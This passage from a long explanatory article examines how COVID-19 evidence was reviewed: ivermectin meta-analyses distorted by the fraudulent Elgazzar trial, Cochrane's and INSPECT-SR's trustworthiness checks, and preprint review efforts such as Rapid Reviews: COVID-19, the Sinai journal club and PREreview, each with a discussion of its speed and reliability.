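The estimate had already shrunk before the fraud allegations, because Hill's team added new trials. It shrank again when *Meta-analysis of Randomized Trials of Ivermectin to Treat SARS-CoV-2 Infection* (Hill, Garratt and colleagues, 2021) removed the Elgazzar and Raad trials entirely and left trials at high risk of bias out of the main analysis. One of the high-risk trials was an Iranian study of 180 patients by Niaee and colleagues. Its treatment groups differed markedly from the start, which should be uncommon under random assignment.

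Adding the Elgazzar and Niaee trials back to the low-risk ones shows how much influence they had. Niaee and colleagues reported four deaths among 120 patients on ivermectin and 11 among 60 others. With inverse-variance weighting, in which precise trials count for more, the results are:

| Trials combined | Risk ratio for death (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Low-risk trials only | 0.96 (0.56–1.66) |
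| Low-risk trials and Elgazzar | 0.70 (0.42–1.17) |
| Low-risk trials, Elgazzar and Niaee | 0.55 (0.35–0.88) |

Elgazzar's trial has only 13% of the weight in the second row, but its result is so extreme that including it changes the reduction in deaths from 4% to 30%. With Niaee's trial as well, the reduction is 45% and statistically significant. Bryant's and Hill's teams both used random-effects models, which make the weights more equal and so would give these two trials more influence.

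Ivermectin's defenders correctly pointed out that the case for the drug did not depend on Elgazzar's trial alone. When Bryant's team removed that trial from their meta-analysis, the risk ratio rose from 0.38 to 0.51 (confidence interval 0.27 to 0.95), so the benefit was still statistically significant. Pierre Kory, a doctor who had promoted ivermectin before a US Senate committee, and his co-authors also recalculated their meta-analyses and reported that the estimates hardly changed. But when Meyerowitz-Katz reran two meta-analyses without Elgazzar's trial, the benefit shrank, and it disappeared when he removed another poor-quality study.

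The argument was therefore largely about whether to exclude trials like Niaee's, for which the evidence of a problem was weaker. Alexandros Marinos, in Do Your Own Research's *Ivermectin much less than you needed*, objected to some of the fraud checkers' methods, particularly Carlisle's test of whether the groups' characteristics at the start of a trial are too different, or too similar, to result from random assignment. The test can raise false alarms because its simplest version treats related characteristics, such as height and weight, as independent. This is a fair reason not to call a trial fraudulent on that test alone, but it does not weaken the case against Elgazzar's trial, which rests on repeated patients and impossible dates.

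Prevention trials had the same weakness. Bryant's team had estimated that ivermectin prevented 86% of infections, based on three trials, one of them Elgazzar's. In *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19*, Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues (2022) found four trials and rated one as potentially fraudulent, two at high risk of bias and one as raising some concerns. They found no significant effect on confirmed infections, but because no trial was at low risk of bias, they could conclude little about whether ivermectin prevents infection.

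Corrections reached readers slowly. The journal posted its expression of concern in August 2021, but Hill's original article did not yet link to it when Retraction Watch's *Ivermectin meta analysis to be retracted revised say authors* (2021) was published. Anyone who opened the article could still read that ivermectin cut deaths by more than half. The journal eventually retracted the paper, including its first revision, and published a separate article in its place.

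### Cochrane's stricter rules

Popp and colleagues got a different answer in Cochrane's *Ivermectin for preventing and treating COVID-19*, a living review with weekly searches. From the start, they excluded trials that compared ivermectin with drugs that don't work against COVID-19, such as hydroxychloroquine. That rule would have excluded Elgazzar's trial, whose comparison patients received hydroxychloroquine, even if nobody had questioned its data. In the first version, published two weeks after Research Square withdrew Elgazzar's preprint, they included 14 trials and concluded that the effects of ivermectin were uncertain.

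This version also needed correction. For the 2022 update, Popp and colleagues accepted only trials registered before they began. They also checked for ethical approval and plausible results, according to the Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine's article *Ivermectin for COVID-19 review update*. They excluded seven of the original 14 trials, six because of late registration and one because it was not randomised. They set aside another 28 possible trials, which were unpublished or had unexplained discrepancies, until the investigators answered their questions.

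Checking registration dates is quick and requires no patient records, and it would have excluded Elgazzar's trial for a second reason. But a fraudster can register on time, and because many honest investigators register late, the rule probably discarded some sound data in return for a better chance of avoiding false data.

The updated review included 11 trials with 3,409 participants:

| Patients | Outcome | Participants | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Certainty |
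|---|---|---|---|---|
| In hospital | Death | 230 | 0.60 (0.14–2.51) | Very low |
| In hospital | Ventilation or death | 118 | 0.82 (0.33–2.04) | Very low |
| At home | Death | 2,860 | 0.77 (0.47–1.25) | Moderate |
| At home | Hospital admission or death | 590 | 1.09 (0.20–6.02) | Low |

The Cato Institute's *Reconsidering Ivermectin* objected that the review by Popp and colleagues included so few trials that it was almost bound to find no significant benefit. This is a good statistical point for hospital patients. If 10% of patients die under usual care, a trial needs about 870 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of deaths, and the review had 230. But the review rated the certainty of this evidence very low and said it was unknown whether ivermectin helped these patients, rather than claiming that it failed.

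The criticism is partly valid for outpatients too. Popp and colleagues wrote that ivermectin "probably" has little or no effect on deaths among outpatients, although the interval runs from 53% fewer deaths to 25% more. The wording is easier to defend in absolute terms, because few outpatients died in either group. More trials would have narrowed the intervals, but they would have made the answer more reliable only if they were trustworthy.

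### A website with 231 versions

An anonymous group called CovidAnalysis has run a "real-time" meta-analysis of ivermectin on its own website. By July 2024, *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (CovidAnalysis, 2024) was on version 231 and covered 105 studies. It still reported significantly fewer deaths and less need for ventilation with ivermectin. The BMJ review of COVID-19 drugs and the Bern review of asymptomatic infection each reached five versions, so the website was far more up to date by the usual measure, the number of versions.

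The meta-analysis's main weakness was how it chose and combined studies. An earlier version pooled 29 studies and got a risk ratio of 0.33 with a narrow interval. *Exploring some questions about meta-analysis (using ivermectin as an example)* (2022), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, argued that an analyst can do little with studies that have large, unknown biases except leave them out. Averaging reduces random errors, which tend to cancel out, but it does not remove biases that all favour the drug. Adding more studies with such biases only makes the wrong answer look more precise.

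The website also pooled one result from each study, although one might concern deaths and another symptoms or virus tests. The combined risk ratio therefore has no clear medical meaning. Alexander reviewed each trial on the site's list and found that its choice of outcomes often made the drug look better. Elgazzar's discredited trial was not on the list he examined, so removing it had not solved the problem.

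The site's owners criticised Cochrane in return, arguing that Popp and colleagues diluted the effects by splitting patients and outcomes into small groups, and that the reviewers' funding deserved scrutiny. Splitting does reduce statistical power, as the figures for hospital patients show, but it avoids averaging deaths among hospital patients with coughs among outpatients. The question about funding is reasonable, but readers could check only Cochrane's authors for conflicts of interest, because the site's authors were anonymous.

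### The large trials

By 2024, three large trials had tested ivermectin in outpatients. TOGETHER in Brazil and ACTIV-6 in the United States compared it with a placebo. In the British trial, PRINCIPLE, patients knew whether they were receiving ivermectin.

| Trial | Patients on ivermectin / comparison | Daily dose | Main result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOGETHER, 2022 | 679 / 679 | 0.4 mg/kg for 3 days | Hospital admission or long emergency visit: 14.7% v 16.3%; risk ratio 0.90 (0.70–1.16) |
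| ACTIV-6, 2022 | 817 / 774 | 0.4 mg/kg for 3 days | Median recovery: 12 v 13 days; hazard ratio 1.07 (0.96–1.17) |
| ACTIV-6, 2023 | 602 / 604 | 0.6 mg/kg for 6 days | Median recovery: 11 v 11 days; hazard ratio 1.02 (0.92–1.13) |
| PRINCIPLE, 2024 | 2,157 / 3,256 | 0.3–0.4 mg/kg for 3 days | Recovery about two days sooner; hazard ratio 1.15 (1.07–1.23) |

The hazard ratio here compares how quickly patients recovered, and a value above 1 favours ivermectin. In TOGETHER, 21 patients on ivermectin and 24 on placebo died. In the first ACTIV-6 test, ten patients on ivermectin and nine on placebo went to hospital or died. In the second, the numbers were five and two.

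Supporters of the drug objected that the early trials used too low a dose. The second ACTIV-6 test addressed this by giving patients three times the total dose used in the first. Supporters also argued that treatment began too late, because patients had often been ill for several days. Most doctors would see patients at that stage, so the trials were a fair test of ordinary use, but they provide less evidence about treatment on the first day of symptoms.

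Among large trials, PRINCIPLE had the result most favorable to ivermectin. Patients given the drug reported recovering about two days sooner, and the interval for the difference did not include zero. But they knew they were taking ivermectin, and may have reported feeling better because they expected to. The investigators had decided in advance that a hazard ratio of at least 1.2 would be a worthwhile benefit, and they estimated a 19% probability that the true effect was that large. Ivermectin did not reduce hospital admissions or deaths (odds ratio 1.02, interval 0.63 to 1.62). The two placebo-controlled ACTIV-6 tests of ivermectin found little or no difference in recovery time, so patients' expectations probably explain at least part of PRINCIPLE's result.

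Some early trials may have found a real benefit because ivermectin kills Strongyloides, a worm that can cause fatal disease in people who take steroids, as many COVID-19 patients did. *Comparison of Trials Using Ivermectin for COVID-19* combined 12 trials with 3,901 patients. The risk ratio for death was 0.25 (interval 0.09 to 0.70) where the worm was common, compared with 0.84 (0.60 to 1.18) where it was rare. The explanation is plausible, but the trials had few deaths, and the researchers estimated infection rates for whole regions instead of testing the patients. Trials in different regions also differed in many other ways.

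In 2026, *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection* reviewed 40 randomised trials and found no significant effect on deaths. Without the trials at high risk of bias, the risk ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.18. A small benefit is still possible, but the data are not compatible with reductions of 56% or 62%.

### Should reviewers demand patient records?

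In September 2021, Lawrence, Meyerowitz-Katz, James Heathers, Brown and Sheldrick proposed in a letter to Nature Medicine, *The lesson of ivermectin*, that meta-analysts start requesting and inspecting individual participant data from every trial. If investigators would not or could not share suitably anonymised records, meta-analysts should rate the trial at high risk of bias or exclude it. Once they had checked the data, they could still combine the published summary figures instead of running a new analysis from the records.

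A strict rule that trials must share their full records could exclude good trials along with fraudulent ones, because many records are hard to get. Nevitt and colleagues (2017) examined 760 meta-analyses that set out to use individual participant data, and only 25% of the teams obtained it for every eligible trial. Even Axfors and colleagues, who needed little more than counts of deaths for their hydroxychloroquine analysis, got no reply from many investigators. Sharing full records may also require patients' consent, approval from an ethics committee and a contract between universities, and privacy law might prevent an honest team from sharing its data.

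Checking records also takes time and skill that most review teams lack. Brown found serious problems in Elgazzar's file within hours, but the copying was crude and the file was already available. A more careful fabricator might leave no repeated patients, and reviewers could then trust a false trial more because its data were open.

A reply in the same journal, *Meta-analyses based on summary data can provide timely, thorough and reliable evidence* (2022), argues against dismissing such reviews yet. The steroid meta-analysis supports that view. Sterne and colleagues worked from summary figures, and requiring full records from all seven trials might have delayed the answer.

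It would be more workable to request the records of any trial that could change the conclusion. Reviewers can identify these trials by repeating the analysis with each trial removed in turn. In early 2021 this would have drawn attention to Elgazzar's trial, whose records were already online. If a trial's investigators refused to share their records, reviewers could report the result with and without that trial and lower their certainty.

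### Trustworthiness checks since 2021

Cochrane introduced a policy on problematic studies in 2021, a few months before the Elgazzar withdrawal. It covers any study whose data raise serious questions, whether or not a journal has retracted it. Retraction can take years, and some journals never act. Reviewers can contact the investigators and keep a suspect trial out of the analysis while they wait for a reply, as Popp and colleagues did in their ivermectin update.

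The policy left reviewers to decide which warning signs to look for. Jack Wilkinson of the University of Manchester led the development of INSPECT-SR, a tool for assessing whether randomised trials are trustworthy. His team collected possible checks from experts, tried them out on trials in Cochrane reviews and used further surveys and meetings to choose among them. The version released in 2025 groups the checks into four areas:

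- **Notices after publication**, such as retractions and expressions of concern about the trial or the same team's other work.
- **Conduct and transparency**, including registration, ethical approval and whether the team could have recruited so many patients in the stated time.
- **Text and figures**, such as copied passages or images.
- **Results**, including impossible numbers, implausible similarities between groups and contradictions between tables.

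Reviewers can do most of this with published material. Elgazzar's trial would have raised concerns in at least three of the four areas before anyone opened the patient file. Using the tool still requires judgement, because honest research often contains a single late registration or arithmetic error. It also adds work to reviews that are already hard to keep current, as the Bern and Cochrane teams found.

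Retracted trials are a simpler problem, but they still distort reviews. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (2025), Chang Xu and colleagues identified 1,330 retracted trials and 847 systematic reviews that had included at least one of them in a meta-analysis. When they repeated 3,902 of the meta-analyses without the retracted trials, the direction of the result changed in 8%, statistical significance changed in 16%, and the size of the effect changed by more than half in 16%. They also traced 68 reviews with distorted conclusions into 157 clinical guideline documents.

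These percentages apply only to meta-analyses that contained a retracted trial, so they don't measure how often medical evidence in general is wrong. They also don't account for fraudulent trials that haven't been retracted.

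## Rapid Reviews: COVID-19, a journal that reviewed preprints hosted elsewhere

Elgazzar's ivermectin preprint was public for eight months before anyone showed that its data were unreliable. MIT Press and the University of California, Berkeley had launched the overlay journal Rapid Reviews: COVID-19 in June 2020, a few months before he posted it, to catch weak preprints much sooner.

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave $350,000 for the launch, according to MIT News' *The MIT Press and UC Berkeley launch Rapid Reviews*. The announcement promised reviews "in a matter of days", compared with four weeks or more at ordinary journals. Nick Lindsay, the director of journals at MIT Press, wanted to debunk poor research and draw attention to good research.

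### From preprint server to published review

Authors did not submit papers to the journal, as Inside Higher Ed reported at the launch. Its own team picked them. Stefano Bertozzi, a professor of health policy at Berkeley and the founding editor-in-chief, described the process at a meeting in May 2021, reported in Science Editor's *Overlay Journals, Overlay Reviews* (2021):

1. COVIDScholar, a search tool built at Berkeley and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, gathered COVID-19 research from across the internet. The journal sorted the preprints into five broad fields, from medicine to the humanities.
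2. Doctoral students screened them for novelty, importance, urgency and media interest, and chose which ones to send for review.
3. Assistant editors responsible for each field found reviewers, with some help from software.
4. The reviewers wrote reports on the whole paper and rated the strength of its evidence.
5. The journal posted the reports on PubPub, an open publishing platform, with a link to the preprint.

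Reviewers could sign their reports or remain anonymous to readers. The editors always knew who they were and checked for competing interests.

Scientific journals don't usually pick papers because of media interest. Doing so directs scarce reviewers to the claims most likely to mislead a large audience, but a preprint that has already made the news has reached the public before it is reviewed. The preprints the students chose this way were also not a representative sample, so the journal's ratings can't be used to judge how good COVID-19 preprints were in general.

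An ordinary journal can refuse to publish a paper until its authors fix it, but Bertozzi's journal could not, because the papers it reviewed were already public. Bertozzi said that authors could respond to the reviews and that other journals could use them when considering a paper. The journal also planned to publish revised versions of favourably reviewed papers, which gave authors some reason to make changes.

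### The five ratings

Reviewers compare the preprint with an imagined ideal study of the same question. The definitions below come from *About Rapid Reviews Infectious Diseases* on Sciety, a website that collects preprint reviews from many groups. The journal took the name Rapid Reviews\Infectious Diseases in 2023, when it began to cover other diseases.

| Rating | How the study compares with an ideal one | Advice to decision-makers |
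|---|---|---|
| Strong (5) | Little doubt that the results would be very similar | Treat the main claims as conclusive and act on them |
| Reliable (4) | Results likely to be similar, with minor caveats | Act on the main claims, with some room for revision |
| Potentially informative (3) | Results may be similar, but there is substantial doubt | Do not act unless the weaknesses are clear and other evidence agrees |
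| Not informative (2) | Impossible to tell whether the results would match | Do not treat the study as evidence |
| Misleading (1) | The ideal study is at least as likely to find the opposite | Do not use the study in any decision |

Each rating combines a judgement of how believable a study is with a judgement of whether anyone should act on it. The two judgements can differ. In early 2026, three reviewers rated a laboratory study of cerebral malaria "reliable". The study used a model of the brain's blood vessels built from human cells, and one reviewer listed the lack of any confirmation in people or animals as a major weakness. The results may well be sound, but a doctor or health ministry could not act on them yet.

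The two lowest ratings also overlap. If a study is so poor that it gives no information, an ideal study might be as likely to disagree with it as to agree, which meets the definition of "misleading".

### The Yan report: reviewed in ten days, seen in two

On 14 September 2020, Li-Meng Yan, a virologist who had left the University of Hong Kong, and three other named authors posted a paper on Zenodo. The paper claimed that features of the coronavirus's genome showed it was made in a laboratory. Zenodo is a general research repository that accepts uploads from anyone with an email address and publishes them immediately, while bioRxiv took four or five days to check a submission before releasing it.

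Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cloaked Science* reconstructed what followed from archived copies of the Zenodo page:

| Date in 2020 | Event | Total views on Zenodo |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September | Yan posts the paper | 156,769 |
| 15 September | Yan discusses it on Fox News, to an estimated 4.85 million viewers | |
| 16 September | Twitter has suspended Yan's account; Facebook has put warnings on clips of the interview | 404,163 |
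| 18 September | National Geographic publishes a virologist's criticism | |
| 21 September | A Johns Hopkins team publishes a critique | |
| 24 or 25 September | Rapid Reviews: COVID-19 publishes its reviews | |
| 8 October | Yan posts a second paper | About 850,000 |

The journal's four reviewers, Robert Gallo, Takahiko Koyama, Adam Lauring and Marvin Reitz, rated the paper misleading, according to a press release reprinted in Lab Manager's *COVID-19 Research* (2020). They wrote that Yan and her co-authors had not provided enough evidence, that the data and methods did not support their claims, and that some claims were baseless. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020) had reached a similar verdict a few days earlier. Its team found contradictory and inaccurate statements in the paper and criticised its reliance on flawed earlier work. Both groups were judging the paper's evidence,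 and their verdicts do not settle where the virus came from.

Ten days is very fast for a scientific journal, but it was too slow to reach many of the preprint's readers in time. Nearly half of the views recorded by 8 October came in the first three days, and even a review finished in 48 hours would have come after the Fox News interview. The early peak is clear, although the view counts are a rough guide because they include sceptics and journalists and leave out people who read copies on other sites.

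Before the reviews came out, scientists had already criticised the paper in the press, and the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to preprint entitled ‘Unusual features of the SARS-CoV-2 genome suggesting* had given journalists comments from other researchers. Twitter and Facebook had acted more than a week before the reviews, so the reviews can't have prompted those decisions. The journal added reviews by four named experts and a plain verdict that people could cite later.

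Anyone who opened the paper on Zenodo could easily have missed that verdict, and by February 2021 the paper had passed a million views. Zenodo's curators considered removing it but decided to keep it so that critics would have something to discuss and cite. However, the site had no discussion forum and no label to show that experts had rejected a paper's claims. This is a basic weakness of preprint overlays, because the journal publishes its criticism separately from the paper and can't make the server connect the two.

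Yan's second paper, which also tried to rebut her academic critics, had about 230,000 views by then. The reviews may partly explain the smaller audience, but the story was also no longer new, and Zenodo's COVID-19 section, which had accepted the first paper, did not accept the second. MIT Press issued its press release about the reviews on the day the second paper appeared, 24 days after the first.

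### The Solidarity trial: a good preprint

The journal also reviewed a preprint that needed no debunking. On 15 October 2020, *Repurposed antiviral drugs for COVID-19* (Pan, Peto and colleagues, 2020) reported interim results from WHO's Solidarity trial. The trial had randomly assigned 11,266 hospital patients in 30 countries to standard care or to one of four drugs: remdesivir, hydroxychloroquine, lopinavir or interferon. None of the drugs clearly reduced deaths.

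*Repurposed Antiviral Drugs for Covid-19* (2020), Sciety's page on the preprint, lists four signed reviews. Three reviewers rated the trial "reliable" and the fourth, Emily Walsh, rated it "potentially informative". The journal put the same summary on all four reviews, describing the study as reliable. The two ratings are only one step apart, but that step is the most important on the scale, because a health official could act on a reliable trial alone but should wait for other evidence if the trial is only potentially informative.

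The reviewers called the trial thorough but wanted fuller descriptions of the protocol, patient eligibility and adverse reactions. The Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium's *Repurposed antiviral drugs for COVID-19*, a separate review of the preprint, noted other limitations, including sparse follow-up after patients left hospital. These points are useful, but none undermines the main result.

The journal was a little too confident when it summarized the trial as suggesting that the drugs had no effect on important outcomes. NEJM Journal Watch reported that, in the published version, the death rate with remdesivir was 0.95 times the rate with standard care, with a confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.11. That interval is consistent with a drop in deaths of almost a fifth or a rise of about a tenth.

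The New England Journal of Medicine published Pan and colleagues' report on 11,330 patients in the trial on 2 December, 48 days after the preprint. For a trial this prominent, preprint reviewers have only a few weeks to help readers before an ordinary journal finishes reviewing it.

Sciety also shows automated reports on the preprint, and their mistakes suggest what the human reviewers contributed. Blinding normally means hiding from patients or staff who receives which treatment. Under "blinding", one program quoted a passage about the trial's executive group, which did not know the results when it decided when to release them, although patients and doctors knew which drug each patient was getting. Another program found no statement that the trial was registered, although the same report quoted its registration numbers.

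### How far reviewers agreed

A rating is of little use if it depends mainly on which expert the editors asked. According to the press release, all four reviewers of the Yan report rated it misleading, but that was an extreme case. Rapid Reviews\Infectious Diseases (2025) announced reviews of 25 preprints between late August and early November 2025, and those posts are a better test of whether reviewers agree.

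| Gap between the highest and lowest rating | Preprints |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| One step | 12 |
| Two steps | 4 |

Ratings for 21 of the 25 preprints were no more than one step apart. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem, because reviewers gave no rating below "potentially informative", so ratings could differ by at most two steps, and some would match by chance.

Twenty of the preprints had exactly two ratings. Of those 40 ratings, 30% were "strong", 50% "reliable" and 20% "potentially informative". If reviewers had drawn their ratings at random in those proportions, the chance of a match would have been:

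0.30² + 0.50² + 0.20² = 0.38

That would give between seven and eight matches in 20, and there were eight. Chance would also give ten one-step gaps, and there were ten. Within this range, then, knowing one reviewer's rating was almost no help in predicting the other's.

Twenty preprints are too few to rule out some real agreement. Editors may choose reviewers with different expertise, who notice different faults. The sample also has no bad papers, which reviewers probably agree about more readily. Still, a single expert's rating of a preprint as "strong" or "reliable" is weak evidence of its quality.

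The written reports are more useful than the ratings. The journal's reviews on Hypothesis (2026), a service for commenting on web pages, include three reviews of a preprint about detecting viruses in wastewater. One reviewer rated it "potentially informative", another "reliable" and the third "strong". The first reviewer explained that only the less strict of two methods had detected H5N1 bird flu, and that samples from one site over one year could not show a reproducible seasonal pattern.

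The reviewer who chose "strong" also questioned the developers' claims that the method was unbiased and affordable on a larger scale, and asked for more validation. Those comments are hard to reconcile with a rating that means decision-makers should act without reservation. All three reviewers raised similar concerns about the word "unbiased" or about how the researchers had filtered their data, so they agreed more about the paper's faults than their ratings suggest.

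### Output, speed and labour

On 1 December 2025, Sciety's *Evaluated articles* listed 549 preprints reviewed by the journal and its successor. That count is probably too low, because it had risen by only 13 from 536 in early June 2025, while the journal announced reviews of 25 preprints in just over two of those six months. In June 2026, the journal's reviews filled 67 pages of Sciety's *Latest preprint reviews* at ten preprints per page, for a total of between 661 and 670.

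On the higher count, the journal has reviewed about two preprints a week since July 2020, including those on other diseases. At the launch, Bertozzi hoped to build software to support the review of "hundreds of preprints per week". Software could gather and sort papers at that rate, but each paper still needed two or more experts with time to read it. The Bern team had run into the same limit with its automated searches.

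Bertozzi described the journal as mainly a volunteer effort with an editorial office at Berkeley. The Gates Foundation has since become its funder. Dividing the first grant by the number of reviews doesn't give the cost per review, because the largest contribution was unpaid time.

The journal had promised reviews within days, but this was hard to do routinely. On one page of Sciety's list, nine preprints from spring 2025 have usable dates. The time from posting to the latest review ranged from 15 to 136 days, with a median of 41, which is no faster than the four or more weeks the journal had set out to beat. These figures are approximate because Sciety seems to give the date of a preprint's latest version, which can make the wait look shorter, while counting to the last review can make it look longer. They also come from a period when fewer preprints were urgent. The Yan reviews show that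 the editors could move faster for a paper they considered important.

### Do the ratings predict anything?

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether the ratings predicted which preprints would later be published, corrected or retracted. A researcher could check this for every rated preprint using public data, since each review has a date and a link to its preprint.

Publication would be a weak test of the ratings. *Forecasting the publication and citation outcomes of COVID-19 preprints* (2022) followed 400 preprints that had attracted a lot of online attention, 70% of which were published in a journal within a year. If the preprints that Bertozzi's team chose were similar, someone who predicted publication every time would be right about 70% of the time. Journal editors could also read the reviews, so a good rating might help a paper get published even if its results were wrong.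 And journals often accept poor work, as Wynants and colleagues found with prediction models.

Retraction is a more serious failure but probably too rare to study here. If 1% (an invented figure) of the preprints the journal reviewed were retracted, there would be only six or seven cases to compare. Retractions also depend on whether anyone investigates, and an expert's low rating might prompt an investigation.

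A rating is supposed to predict whether an ideal study would reach the same conclusion. A better test would therefore compare the rated preprints with the much larger or better studies that researchers later ran on some of the same questions. Independent judges who had not seen the ratings could make the comparison, and even a modest sample would show whether "reliable" findings held up more often than "potentially informative" ones. Until someone does this, the ratings are best treated as the opinions of a few informed readers.

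### JMIRx: asking the authors first

JMIR Publications, a publisher of medical journals, runs JMIRx, a group of three overlay journals for medicine, biology and psychology. The JMIRx editors also scan preprint servers for interesting work, but they review a paper only if its authors agree. Gunther Eysenbach, the publisher's chief executive, explained the process at the same meeting as Bertozzi.

Authors can choose a traditional review, comments from a wider group or a transcribed discussion among interested readers. They then revise the paper and post the new version on the preprint server. Other journals can offer to publish it, and JMIRx can publish it if none does.

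Authors who ask for criticism are more likely to act on it, and the improved paper replaces the old one where readers will find it. Neither was assured at Bertozzi's journal. But authors with something to hide can decline review, and people who want to spread a political claim have little reason to accept it. JMIRx is therefore better suited to improving honest papers, while a journal that reviews papers without permission can also warn readers about bad ones.

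### After the pandemic

The team kept its basic method when the journal became Rapid Reviews\Infectious Diseases in 2023. Graduate students and specialists still use COVIDScholar to help find preprints, and reviewers use the five ratings. One difference is author responses, which Bertozzi presented as an advantage in 2021 but which Sciety's profile of the journal lists as not included.

The lack of low ratings in autumn 2025 also suggests that the journal's emphasis has changed. The students may now choose better papers, or the journal may mostly publicise its favourable reviews. Either way, with those 25 preprints the team drew attention to good research much more than it debunked poor research.

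The journal was still publishing reviews in January 2026, but it seems to have slowed since. Sciety listed 67 pages of its reviews both at the end of March and in June, so the journal can have added at most nine preprints in between.

The journal's submission page now has a section for public submissions, which would depart from the original rule that only its team chose papers. It is unclear whether authors can use this section, because Rapid Reviews\Infectious Diseases has left the publishing software's instructions where its scope and fees should be, and lists open, single anonymous and double anonymous peer review without choosing one.

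## Journal clubs and public comment on preprints

Bertozzi's overlay journal needed a grant, an editorial office and a website before it could publish anything. Many research institutes already had journal clubs, whose members could start criticising preprints almost at once. In mid-March 2020, immunologists at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, formed the Sinai Immunology Review Project as research unrelated to COVID-19 was gradually shutting down. More than 50 faculty members, postdoctoral fellows and students took part, according to Mount Sinai's *Students, Postdoctoral Fellows, and Faculty Team Up to Advance Immunology Research*. They worked in five steps:

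1. They ranked each new COVID-19 preprint on bioRxiv and medRxiv by its relevance to immunology.
2. A student or fellow who specialised in that part of the immune system reviewed each of the most relevant preprints in detail. The template in Mount Sinai's *covid-19_sinai_reviews* has headings for the main findings, limitations and significance.
3. A faculty member checked the review.
4. The team posted it beside the preprint on the server, and on a website of its own.
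5. Each week, the team summarised three promising findings for the journal Nature Reviews Immunology.

Readers could easily find these reviews because they were posted beside the preprints. By contrast, people who read the Yan report on Zenodo could easily miss the expert reviews published by Bertozzi's journal.

The team ranked far more preprints than it reviewed. *Sinai Immunology Review Project*, a listing by ASAPbio, a non-profit that promotes preprints in biology, gives an early count of 118 reviews from 1,772 ranked preprints, or about 7%. Mount Sinai counted 130 reviews from more than 2,000 preprints slightly later, and does not appear to have published a final total.

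The Sinai team wrote its first 118 reviews in less than three months, or at least ten a week, while Bertozzi's journal has averaged about two preprints a week. Each Sinai review needed only a trainee and a faculty member from the same institute, whereas the journal had to find two or more outside experts. But the Sinai team ranked preprints by their relevance to immunology, not by how much harm they could do, so a misleading preprint about school closures would have ranked low.

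According to ASAPbio's listing, the reviewers covered the whole paper but did not check code or data, and the process did not provide for a reply from the authors. Reviewers working this way can notice a weak design or an exaggerated conclusion, but they would probably miss invented patients like those in Elgazzar's file. Mount Sinai reported that readers viewed its summaries more than 10,000 times within days of the first ones appearing in the journal. It did not report how many errors the reviewers found.

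### Oxford, Johns Hopkins and a joint club

About 100 research students and early-career researchers at the University of Oxford volunteered for a similar project, OxImmuno. They read and summarised new papers, mainly to help colleagues who were working on COVID-19. In July 2020 they also began a blog with simpler explanations, as the University of Oxford's *Welcome to the Oximmuno Blog* (2020) describes. The Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium at Johns Hopkins University had a wider scope, as its reviewers assessed journal articles as well as preprints and covered public health as well as laboratory and clinical research.

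In late 2020, the Oxford and Mount Sinai groups combined their clubs and extended them to immunology in general. The organisers told ASAPbio that they wanted to reduce the bias that comes from relying on a single institution. Seventy people attended the first joint session. The Karolinska Institute in Stockholm later joined, and the group became the Preprint Club.

In *The Preprint Club*, Richter, Gea-Mallorquí and colleagues (2023) evaluated their own journal club. Between November 2020 and July 2022, members discussed 113 preprints in 62 online sessions. An early-career researcher presented each preprint for 20 minutes, followed by 10 minutes of discussion. Everyone then anonymously scored the preprint's novelty, significance and scientific quality from 1 to 5, for a total out of 15. The club considered preprints with at least 11.5 points for a summary in Nature Reviews Immunology.

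While the club had only two institutions, members gave higher scores to preprints their own colleagues presented. The difference disappeared after a third institution joined. Richter et al. credit the wider membership, but members also had more practice by then, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

Preprints with higher total scores were cited somewhat more often once they appeared in journals. That relationship came from the scores for novelty and significance, while the score for scientific quality was not correlated with citations. Citations mostly measure how much interest a paper attracts, so the quality scores may still have been accurate, but the evaluation provides no evidence that members could tell sound preprints from unsound ones. A summary in a prominent journal may also have brought a preprint some of its later citations.

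Preprint authors were mostly positive in an anonymous survey, and 59% of those who replied had used the club's review to improve their manuscript. Only 15% had mentioned the review to a journal editor. Some wanted the club to notify them directly when it posted a review. Others wanted the review before they submitted to a journal, when they would have had more time to use it.

### A questionnaire and a pool of volunteers

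Outbreak Science Rapid PREreview offered an even quicker kind of review. Two non-profit groups, PREreview and Outbreak Science, had developed it shortly before the pandemic. Anyone with an ORCID account, a free identifier for researchers, could request or write a review of an outbreak-related preprint. Reviewers answered a short set of questions with "yes", "no", "not applicable" or "unsure", and could also answer two open questions. The website combined the answers in a bar chart. A browser extension let people read and write reviews without leaving the preprint server.

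The questions were worded so that "yes" was always the favourable answer, for example to whether the authors had made their data available. Readers could quickly see where several reviewers had found something missing. But such a chart gives every question the same prominence, even if one fault makes the study useless. A reviewer could have answered "yes" about data availability for Elgazzar's ivermectin preprint, even though the shared data held the strongest evidence against the trial.

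Editors kept asking the same overworked experts to review COVID-19 papers. In April 2020, six publishers (PeerJ, the Royal Society, Hindawi, F1000 Research, PLOS and eLife) started the COVID-19 Rapid Review Initiative with PREreview. Volunteers promised to review quickly and to let a journal that rejected a paper pass their reviews to the next journal, so that new referees would not have to repeat the work.

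Greaves and Treadway report in *Does creating a rapid reviewer pool improve trust in COVID-19 peer review?* that more than 1,000 people volunteered for the rapid reviewer pool within two weeks, and over 1,800 within about six months. The pool later passed 2,000. More than 20 organisations joined, including Springer Nature and MIT Press.

These figures count people who offered to help, not completed reviews. The volunteers were originally meant to review papers already submitted to journals. PREreview later emailed more than 1,700 of them to invite them to review preprints on its platform too, so that editors could see early which papers deserved attention. When the organisers described the plan to ASAPbio, they still listed getting the volunteers to review preprints as a challenge.

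Editors also had reasons not to rely on the preprint reviews. In early responses to a survey by the organisers, editors said they needed to know each reviewer's name, affiliation, expertise and any competing interests. PREreview's platform allowed pseudonyms and did not require a statement of competing interests with each review. Anonymity may encourage junior researchers to criticise senior ones, but here it made their criticism less useful to editors. Editors also wanted an automatic alert when someone had reviewed a preprint of a paper they were handling, which the organisers were still designing.

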